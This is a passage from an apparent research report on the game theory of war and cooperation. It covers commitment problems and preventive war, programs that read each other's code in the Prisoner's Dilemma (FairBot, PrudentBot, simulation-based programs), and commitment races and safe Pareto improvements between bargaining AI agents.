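If states fight because a promise would not hold, it is not obvious why they ever stop. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that Powell's mechanism explains an end to the war only if one side destroys the other. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended with both sides still able to fight. If those states could make peace while the commitment problem remained, it can hardly have caused the wars. Gartzke went further, arguing that every rational explanation of war must involve uncertainty. If he is right, full transparency would end war between rational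 states.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev answer him with a model in which two fully informed states fight a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. Peace holds only if each state believes that a surprise attack would lead to a long and costly war. At first neither believes this, because both would want to settle as soon as possible after such an attack. As the fighting destroys more of what they are fighting over, they have less to gain from continuing, and the threat of a long war becomes believable enough to support a settlement. In this model, fighting can solve a commitment problem without eliminating either side, and a large shift in power is not enough to cause a war. Powell's condition may therefore predict too many wars.

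### When learning more leads to war

Powell criticises most models of private information for assuming that states would never fight if they had full information. If some pairs would fight even then, a state may discover that it faces a rival it would rather fight than satisfy.

Suppose the stronger state in the first example does not know whether its rival is rising. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its probability of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 next year, and an 80% chance that it will stay at 0.8. This time the stronger state makes the offers. It can keep the peace by giving its rival 0.18 this year, which is enough to satisfy the rival whether or not it is rising. Peace is worth 8.2 to the stronger state if the rival is not rising and 4.15 if it is, an average of 7.39. War is worth 7.2, so the stronger state chooses peace.

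Now suppose an inspection reveals the rival's type before the stronger state decides. If the rival is rising, the best peaceful outcome is 4.33, so the stronger state attacks. The inspection therefore raises the risk of war from zero to 20%. Because it also raises the stronger state's average payoff to 8.0, that state would want the inspection.

The effect reverses if the stronger state is slightly more suspicious at the start. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is rising, peace is worth only 6.99 to it on average, so it attacks without waiting to find out. An inspection would now reduce the risk of war from 100% to 30%, because the state would attack only if it learned that its rival was rising. In this example, the stronger state stays at peace without an inspection only if its suspicion is below about 25%.

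Powell's main historical case is Britain, which became more certain in 1939 that it could not accommodate Hitler. Certainty about a rival's goals plays a similar role in the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, where preventive war is rational only when a declining state knows that a rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. A declining state that is unsure can contain the rising state in limited ways short of war. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake friendliness, so the declining state can put more trust in any cooperation it sees.

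Learning can also prolong a war that has already started. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines private information with shifting power. In the model, a state may learn through fighting that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, so it demands more and fights on. If private information were the only cause of the war, learning through fighting would instead help the two sides settle.

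In *Rational Quagmires*, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman study a government that does not know the strength of rebels who grow weaker as they fight. They too find that reducing the government's uncertainty can make war more likely, as can improving its ability to keep its promises. But they also argue that private information can produce very long wars, because a government that has failed so far may become more optimistic that the rebels are about to give in. The length of civil wars is therefore weaker evidence for Powell's view than it first appears.

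### When visible arming deters

In the discussion so far, neither state chooses the shift in power. Monteiro's argument that visible arming can keep the peace instead comes from a model in which a state chooses whether to cause it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Their economies grew quickly, but the United States did not see them as threats because neither built a powerful military to match.

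Military investment also takes time to produce results. Suppose the weaker state in the first example, which makes the offers, can build weapons that will be ready next year and will cut its rival's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.3. If it does not arm, it keeps 0.28 a year, worth 2.8 in total. If it arms without its rival noticing, it gets 0.28 this year and can demand much better terms from next year, worth 6.85 in total. If the rival sees the programme in time, it attacks, and the weaker state gets only 1.8. So if the weaker state is certain its rival will notice, it does not arm, and there is no war.

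In this example, a chance of detection slightly above 80% would be enough to deter the weaker state from arming even if the weapons cost nothing, and a lower chance would be enough if they were expensive. When detection is less likely than that, the weaker state is tempted to arm and hope it isn't detected. Debs and Monteiro show that its rival, anticipating this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme. A state that has not armed may then suffer a preventive war because it cannot prove its innocence. They apply this reasoning to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

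The commitment problem remains in this model, because everyone knows the weaker state would exploit its new power if it got the chance. To deter it from arming, the stronger state must be able to see the programme early and be willing to attack. Kocher thinks the United States could probably deter China from building a navy able to project power around the world, because the work would be easy to see and take decades to produce results. A programme that took weeks, or that looked like ordinary civilian work until the end, would leave much less time for the threat of attack to work.

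Peace that depends on transparency favours states that are already strong. A weak state that lets others see everything gives up its best chance of becoming stronger, and it may fear that its rival will demand more later. After the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme, and in 2011 NATO-backed rebels deposed and killed him. According to Debs, this gave Kim Jong Un reason to distrust American assurances when John Bolton, then US national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea.

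Debs, however, finds that such distrust need not cause war. In his model, a weak state that expects its rival to demand more after learning of its weakness holds out for better terms at the start. A large imbalance of power is still dangerous, because the strong state expects a war to be decisive, and a decisive victory would free it from ever having to make concessions again.

### Bargaining over power itself

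A rising state could try to avoid provoking a war by offering to limit its growth in power. Fearon suggested that transferring the sources of power might solve the commitment problem, and in *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) worked out when it would. In his basic model, two fully informed states bargain for two periods over both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

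In the first example, the rising state could give up enough weapons to keep its rival's chance of winning at 0.8. It could then offer the rival 0.72 of the benefits each year and keep 0.28, worth 2.8 in total, compared with 1.8 from war. It would not have to promise to be generous later, because it would not have the strength to demand more.

Chadefaux finds many real cases of states accepting limits on their power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited several navies, including the rapidly growing American one, and involved the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority, which made it harder for either to prepare for war unnoticed.

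Each state in the model can see all the resources that matter, so it can tell whether the other has given up what it promised. Real states need inspectors or sensors to do this, and they have to keep watching. Verifying capabilities is therefore more useful here than knowing intentions, because it lets two states remove the power that would have given one of them a reason to break its word.

The resources must also be something a state can give up in the right amount. It can scrap ships or withdraw troops, but it cannot hand over its experience, morale or knowledge. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it seems, because such qualities win wars only in combination with material resources that a state can reduce. Resources that cannot be divided into small amounts are a harder problem. For example, a first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power so much that giving it up may concede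 too much and keeping it may concede too little.

Money is harder to bargain over because it buys both comfort and weapons. A country may agree to build fewer ships but not to become poorer, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. When the things that states value are also their sources of power, a deal may depend on how patient the states are. In the 15-year decline described earlier, the rising state gave up 99% of the first year's benefits in return for more later. A rising state that cared only about the present would refuse, since an immediate war would be worth 0.18 to it and the deal only 0.01. The danger is greatest when the declining state cares about the distant future and the rising state does not.

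A state that reduces its army to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the rest, so it may prefer war with that neighbour to worse terms from all the others. Leaders may also face opposition at home. In 1930, the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement in London that many in the army and on the political right regarded as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him the same year. Even if a leader survives such a deal, a rival has to consider that a successor who values military strength for its own sake could start rebuilding the forces the agreement removed.

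## Theory: how agents that read each other's code can cooperate

The states in Powell's models fight because nothing holds them to a promise once their incentives change. A computer program, by contrast, does what its code instructs, and anyone who has the code can try to work out what that is. Game theorists have therefore asked what would happen if rivals delegated their decisions to programs that could read each other's code.

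### The Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

Suppose two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate by giving the other player 3 points or defect by taking 1 point for themselves. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the defector gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gets a player 1 more point whatever the other player does, so two rational players who care only about their own points end up with 1 each instead of 3.

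In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read.

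Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, because no program can score more than 1 against a program that always defects. But there are now other equilibria.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz used the program mentioned earlier, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each found the same idea in the 1980s.

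This program does well against a program that always defects, because defecting limits its loss, and against a program that always cooperates, because defecting earns it 4. It does badly against other programs designed to cooperate. Two of these programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code, or if one is written "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate".

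*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but only those thought of in advance. Two governments could therefore use this method if they negotiated the exact text together, but not if they had built their systems separately.

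Responding to what the opponent does would be better than responding to how its code is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the opponent's program and copy its choice, but if both players submit programs that do this, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless loop by using proofs. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It does not have to run the opponent's code, just as a mathematician can prove that a sum is even without adding it up.

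No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot will then never find a proof that a defector cooperates. FairBot can easily prove that a program that always cooperates will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 3, when it could have gotten 4 by defecting.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can show that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no consistent system of this kind can show this for every statement, so the theorem applies only to some statements.

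Suppose two FairBots, F and G, were written by different people in different programming languages. Each program's code shows that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof that G cooperates, which would make F cooperate, and a proof that F cooperates, which would make G cooperate. Because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and each program finds it if it searches for long enough.

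Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline where this proof comes from. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself, and the useful one here is "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs cooperate". Call it S. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The proof system can check that proof, and so can also prove that S has a proof.
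2. Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates if it finds such a proof. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate.
4. That is exactly what S says, so the first three steps have proved S. Since S now has a proof, both programs do cooperate.

The argument never assumes that either program will cooperate. It uses only the fact that each would do so if it found a proof.

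A real program cannot search forever, so Critch had earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough. Checking every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, because the time needed grows exponentially with the proof's length, but software that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues expected that two FairBots built with existing proof software could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem.

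Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4 points, one more than it would get by cooperating. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot because they meet both conditions.

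### When giving the benefit of the doubt leads to defection

FairBot defects unless it has proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues compared it with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

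A proof that both CUPODs defect would make both defect, so, again by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Both programs find it and defect. Two copies of a program like this take whichever action each tries to prove the other will take.

These results are hard to guess. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two FairBots would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly predicted defection.

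CUPOD does even worse against FairBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, giving FairBot 4 and CUPOD 0. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this using the symmetry between the two programs. Suppose both search for proofs up to the same length, and there is a short proof that CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout would turn it into an equally short proof that FairBot defects. CUPOD would find that proof and defect, which contradicts the original proof. So neither program finds the proof it is searching for, and by default FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

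The results also hold when cooperation is likely rather than certain. Suppose each program cooperates 90% of the time once it has proved that the other will cooperate at least 90% of the time. Both then cooperate in at least 80% of cases.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If each would defect once it could predict this, opening their records to each other could end the cooperation, even though neither has changed its aims. Critch and colleagues advise institutions in this position to adopt a rule like FairBot's before becoming more transparent.

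They also suggest how two institutions that already have such a rule could begin to cooperate. After inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff, the institutions would sign a "cooperative affidavit" stating that both will cooperate. The affidavit would not be a contract and would carry no penalties. It would be true because each institution has already arranged to cooperate once it knows that the other will.

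Critch and colleagues have not proved that the analogy with institutions holds. Their theorems apply to agents that can reason precisely about their own reasoning. Officials who disagree about what a rival's rules imply might never reach the conclusion that triggers cooperation, or the one that triggers defection. But the theorems show that greater transparency can help or harm, depending on what each side does when unsure.

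### Cooperating by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) went back to the idea of running the opponent's program and found a simple way to stop the loop. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each step has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates without running another simulation. The program that ran it copies that choice, as does each earlier program, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

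An exploiter gains very little from this program. If the opponent always defects, the program still cooperates 5% of the time, so it averages 0.95 points and the exploiter averages 1.15. The exploiter would get 3 by cooperating. Defecting would score higher only if the program's chance of cooperating outright were above two thirds. Against a program that always cooperates, Oesterheld's program also cooperates and gets 3.

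The table shows how many points each program earns on average. In the last column, the opponent is the same kind of program with differently written code.

| Program | Against one that always defects | Against one that always cooperates | Against a differently written version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checking program | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Simulation program (5%) | 0.95 | 3 | 3 |

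Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. A program that relies on simulation only needs to be able to run the network.

Players can cooperate even if they use different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that his simulation program and FairBot cooperate. FairBot can prove that the simulation program will cooperate if FairBot does, which is enough for Löb's theorem to apply. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulation program, as long as PrudentBot's second test allows for the small chance that the simulation program will cooperate with a defector. The copy-checking program does not cooperate with any of these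 three programs.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a serious fault to cooperate with a program that would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld was less sure when Filan interviewed him in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), because an opponent might choose at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that exploited the first would lose the cooperation of the second. Whether to exploit a program that always cooperates therefore depends on how likely it is that someone designed it as a test.

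### What outcomes programs can support

Programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a general result called a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. A player's punishment payoff is the most it can get when all the other players do their utmost to hold its payoff down. By this theorem, any outcome the players can produce by choosing their strategies independently is a program equilibrium if each player gets at least its punishment payoff, and no program equilibrium gives any player less.

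To support such an outcome, all the players submit the same program, which contains each player's part in the outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If all the programs match, everyone plays their part. If one player's program is different, the others carry out the punishment for that player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. So is an outcome in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them averages of 1.8 and 3.4 points respectively. The first player accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 1. The arrangement would hold even if the second player cooperated only a third of the time.

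The same is true of bargaining. In the first example of a bargaining range, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If neither side can do anything worse to the other than fight, programs could support any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The theorem does not determine which split the two sides will choose. Oesterheld told Filan that he has very mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow many bad outcomes along with the good ones. Having more equilibria also makes it harder for the players to settle on the same one, and rivals may still fight if their programs require different splits.

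The theorem has several other conditions:

- The players must agree on a programming language and on the exact text of the program, so the equilibrium is as fragile as the copy-checking program.
- Every program must finish running. Tennenholtz ensures this by allowing only programs without loops.
- The players must know what each outcome is worth to everyone, or they could not work out which punishments would be severe enough.
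- Only one player deviates at a time. The theorem offers no protection against a group that changes its programs together.

### The gap that simulation leaves

Cooper and colleagues asked how much of the folk theorem still holds if players simulate each other instead of relying on exact copies. With three players, Oesterheld's original program would have to simulate two opponents, each of which would simulate two more. The number of simulations would nearly double at every step, and a 5% chance of stopping would be far too small to end the process.

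Their solution is to pass the same list of random numbers to every simulation. Each program checks the first number on its list and stops if that number is below 0.05. Otherwise it removes the number and passes on the rest, so all the branches stop at the same point. If the players themselves also share a source of random numbers, these programs can support any outcome that gives every player strictly more than its punishment payoff. This includes outcomes that depend on a shared coin toss, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

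Agents cannot achieve some of these outcomes without a shared source. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold, he keeps 14 and the others get nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, who enforces an equal split of 9 each. A lawyer hired by only one pirate has no effect when someone runs off with the gold.

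Suppose one pirate's program runs off with the gold three quarters of the time, depending on a random number. The other two programs simulate him, but each uses its own random numbers, so one simulation may show a theft when the other does not. The chance that both simulations show a theft and both programs hire the lawyer is only nine in sixteen. The thief averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the other two respond by running off with the gold themselves, he still averages about 10.66.

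Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes they can support is still an open question. Allies who must punish a treaty violation together could face a similar problem if each relied on its own unreliable means of detection.

Random numbers are easy to publish, but all the programs would have to use the same ones in the same way. The programs that Cooper and colleagues propose also punish any player that uses private random numbers to make choices. That would be awkward in practice, because people have legitimate reasons to randomise in secret, such as to choose a password.

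### Why the code has to bind

Visible code would not be enough if the players could still change it. Both would then switch to a program that always defects, hoping to get 4 instead of 3.

Program games rule this out because the program a player submits makes the decision. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* therefore describes program equilibrium as a form of conditional delegation, and compares it to a legal contract in which each party commits on condition that the other does too. Each player learns what the other will do by reading its code, and because the code is binding, neither can later choose differently.

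A program that other states can read could in principle avert a preventive war. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked because its rival could not promise to leave it 75% of the benefits every year. If the rising state handed its future decisions to a program that made this offer every year, the declining state could read the program and would prefer peace. But from the second year, the rising state could raise its own share from 25% to 73% by overruling the program. The program would therefore prevent war only if the rising state could not overrule it even after becoming the stronger side.

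All these results therefore assume that the code a player shows is the code that runs. They also assume that nobody, including its owner, can change or overrule the code afterwards, as an army would by ignoring a program that outputs "withdraw".

The third assumption is that the reader can analyse the code, or at least run it. FairBot defects against any program it cannot analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards developers for making their programs easy to check. But developers of large neural networks may not be able to make them easy to check.

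Owners may also have good reasons to keep their code private. Oesterheld told Filan that in practice people will usually not see an opponent's full source code, partly because it may contain secrets. Trading firms already let programs make decisions for them but hide the code, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, and have simulated programs with only partial information about each other.

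Even code that meets all three assumptions may not reveal how strong or resolute its owner is. Suppose a state submits a program that rejects any offer below 0.6. Its rival can see that the program will refuse an offer of 0.5, but not whether the state itself would have accepted that offer.

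## Theory: conflicts that remain between agents that share code

Agents with visible, binding code can make the promise that Fearon's gunslingers could not. Clifton asks what might still make such agents fight. He counts a conflict as costly if all the agents would have preferred some other outcome. His taxonomy of causes is meant to be complete apart from a few implausible cases. It includes Fearon's private information and commitment problems, and adds miscoordination, in which the agents could keep a peaceful settlement but choose incompatible strategies. Fearon left this out because he assumed rivals reach an efficient outcome whenever a stable one exists. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs can be wrong.

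Clifton treats conflicts that are not costly to at least one of the agents separately, because there is then no settlement that everyone prefers.

### Agents that would rather fight

Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be completely indifferent to the costs of fighting. But even mild spite makes other causes of conflict more dangerous by narrowing the bargaining range. In the first example in this report, A accepted any share above 0.5 and B conceded up to 0.7. If each side valued a loss to its opponent half as much as an equal gain for itself, A would hold out for about 0.57 and B would concede only about 0.63. A much smaller disagreement about who would win could then prevent a deal.

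An agent might also be unforgiving, meaning it would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept less than its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements will fight as if they had made binding demands.

Developers could create spiteful agents by accident. If they select agents by how far each one outscores its opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's by more.

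### Secrets for those who cannot exploit them

Private information can still cause war between agents that share code, because an agent may expose a weakness by proving its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country whose inspectors would learn both how strong its rival's army is and where the rival is vulnerable.

In the earlier example, A has a 0.8 chance of winning if strong and 0.4 if weak, and war destroys 20% of the prize. Suppose A is also vulnerable at one of two sites. If B attacks the right site, B gains 0.1 and A loses 0.2. If B attacks the wrong one, B loses 0.15. B will not attack if it has to guess, since it would lose 0.025 on average. But an inspector who measured A's strength would also learn which site to attack. A strong A therefore keeps inspectors out, because even if B offered it 0.74 of the prize after an inspection, the attack would leave A with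 0.54, less than the 0.64 it can expect from war.

A could instead use a program that reads B's program before disclosing anything. It reveals A's secrets only if B's program is committed to offering a fair split for whatever strength A has and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong A would then get 0.74, and B would get 0.26 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from war. A weak A would get 0.42 and could not pass itself off as strong, because B's offer depends on what A proves. Conditional disclosure can therefore guarantee peace in cases where a mediator without proof cannot.

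DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability always have an equilibrium without costly conflict. Their result extends the folk theorem to agents with private information. Each type of agent must expect at least the payoff it would get if punished. The punishers share their private information with one another but not with the agent they are punishing, because that agent might use it to soften the punishment.

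The programs do not have to be identical. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulation program. If their version has a 1% chance of cooperating outright at each step, an agent that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The proof assumes that agents cannot disclose anything false and that their programs control what they do. It also assumes that an agent can show how it will bargain without revealing its secrets, which is difficult if the same code contains both. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other's full code but report only what each agent's rules allowed, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything else. The agents would not need a mediator, but both would have to trust the box.

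DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that human institutions and AI systems both lacked the transparency and the ability to commit that this requires. AIs from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same concern about incompatible designs.

The two programs must also be written to reach the same deal. If A's program requires half of what the two sides save by avoiding war, and B's offers only a quarter, A's program will disclose nothing.

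### Two demands for 60%

Suppose two agents with no secrets dispute a prize worth 1. Each can bind itself either to demand 0.6 or to accept as little as 0.4. If only one demands 0.6, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If neither does, they split the prize equally. If both do, they fight, and each ends up with 0.2.

An agent should expect to do better by demanding 60% if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that the other will demand 60% too. Suppose each agent puts that chance at 25%. Demanding 60% then gives it 0.5 on average, while accepting 40% gives it 0.475. Both therefore commit to demanding 60%. These commitments are incompatible, and the agents fight because both can be relied on to keep them.

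Reading another agent's code would help only an agent that had not yet committed itself. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60%. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

Both agents would be safer if they looked before committing, but an agent that finds its rival already committed to 60% can do no better than accept the remaining 40%. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, if the other sees it. The outcome depends on what each agent knows when it commits, rather than on the time at which it commits. An agent that learns of a rival's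 demand has reason to give in to it, so it may do better to commit before it learns anything or thinks carefully about the consequences.

More accurate observation can intensify the race to commit first. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears in his model if the second player observes the move with even slight error. The second player already expects a particular move and dismisses anything else as an observation error. If agents could read each other's code perfectly, they could not dismiss a surprising commitment as an error, so committing first would be an advantage.

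An agent might bind itself to reject unfair demands no matter who commits first. If its rivals knew this, they would gain nothing by demanding too much. But a rival that did not expect the rule may already have committed to an unfair demand, and the two may disagree about what is fair.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of bargaining. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the second AI can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first gets 67 and the second gets 33. If each AI has adopted the theory that favours it, each will see the other as a bully. They can read each other's rules perfectly, but nothing in the code determines which rule they should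 both follow.

A coin toss may not settle the conflict either. In the 60% example, a coin toss would be worth 0.5 to each agent, but an agent that expects its rival to back down will hold out for 0.6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that even an agent that doesn't expect its rival to back down has an incentive to claim that it does.

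Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. He argues that even an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous may not see the disaster coming, because the race rewards agents for committing early, when they may not yet be wise enough. People seldom fight to the death when a demand is refused, but they also cannot bind themselves for life on a whim, as an AI might by editing its code.

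### Rules for when demands clash

Agents could agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which agents whose demands are incompatible try another way of bargaining, then another if that fails. This helps only if their rules for resolving clashes are compatible at some level of the hierarchy.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a safe Pareto improvement called renegotiation. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In renegotiation, each program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, the programs propose outcomes that would be better for all of them and accept one if their proposals match. The agents can adopt renegotiation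 without agreeing on who should have backed down.

The guarantee holds for any given pair of demands, but making clashes less harmful may tempt agents to demand more. Suppose the two agents in the 60% example choose at random, with odds set so that neither can gain by changing its own. Each demands 60% a third of the time, and they fight 11% of the time. If a fallback turns half of all clashes into an equal split, each agent will demand 60% two thirds of the time, because it has less to fear from a clash. They will then clash 44% of the time and fight in half of those cases, which doubles the risk of war to 22% and lowers each agent's average payoff from 0.47 to 0.43.

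DiGiovanni expects agents to anticipate this problem and to join such a scheme only if joining would not encourage the other side to raise its demands. It is still unclear exactly what rule would ensure this.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes that owners who delegate a game to representatives could jointly change the representatives' instructions while leaving the incentives as they were. If the new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, the representatives should play it the same way, yet every possible result can be at least as good for the owners. However, this compares the results only with those of representatives who play the original game, so an owner might do better still by giving its representative some other instruction, such as to bargain harder.

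Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method avoids a real fight in the 60% example. The agents commit to writing down their demands and revealing them at the same time. If the demands are compatible, they divide the prize accordingly. If the demands clash because both have written 60%, the agents give 0.6 of the prize to an outsider and keep 0.2 each instead of fighting. A clash is as bad for them as before, so they have no reason to change their demands. They benefit by selling the right to the outsider's payment in advance. If the outsider expects a clash 11% of the time, that right is worth about 0.067, so each agent gains 0.033.

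This outsider would profit from a clash, so it must be unable to cause one. The agents must also be unable to raise the price by committing to tougher demands before the sale. The scheme would be hard to apply to a throne or a disputed province, because the winner of the bet must receive something worth 60% of the prize.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study agents that pay only each other. In 50,000 randomly generated games of each size they tested, such payments made safe improvements much more common. But payments cannot help in the 60% example. Every peaceful split already adds up to the whole prize, so making one agent better off after a peaceful split would make the other worse off.

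Agents may also have several safe improvements to choose from and disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this choice harder. Verification may be less of an obstacle. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on promises that the other side can check afterwards, so agents would not always have to reveal their code beforehand.

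### Threats that are only partly credible

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. Partial credibility can be worse than no credibility or nearly complete credibility.

Suppose A threatens to punish B unless B gives up 0.2. A shows B code that would carry out the threat, but neither is sure that the code will control A. A would lose 0.3 by punishing B. B would lose 0.5 if it is poorly defended and 0.25 if it is well defended. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is poorly defended.

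| Chance that the code controls A | Which type of B would give in? | Does A make the threat? | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Neither | No | 0% |
| 60% | Only a poorly defended B | Yes | 18% |
| 90% | Both | Yes | 0% |

At 30%, B would call A's bluff, so A does not threaten. At 60%, the threat works often enough to be worth making, but a well-defended B refuses and may be punished. At 90%, every B gives in and nobody is punished, so greater credibility prevents violence by making extortion reliable. Clifton reports that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk also found that more credible commitments can increase losses from conflict. If methods for verifying code improve gradually, rivals may have to pass through the middle stage, where threats are made but sometimes refused.

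One way to limit the damage is to give an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would treat a threat against something its owner cares about. A rival could then make the harmless threat instead and expect the same concessions, and nobody would suffer much if the rival carried it out. DiGiovanni notes that the AI may have to adopt this goal before it makes any other commitments about bargaining. A developer that strictly prohibited its AI from changing its values could therefore accidentally rule out this protection.

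### Goals that are hard to prove and possible to change

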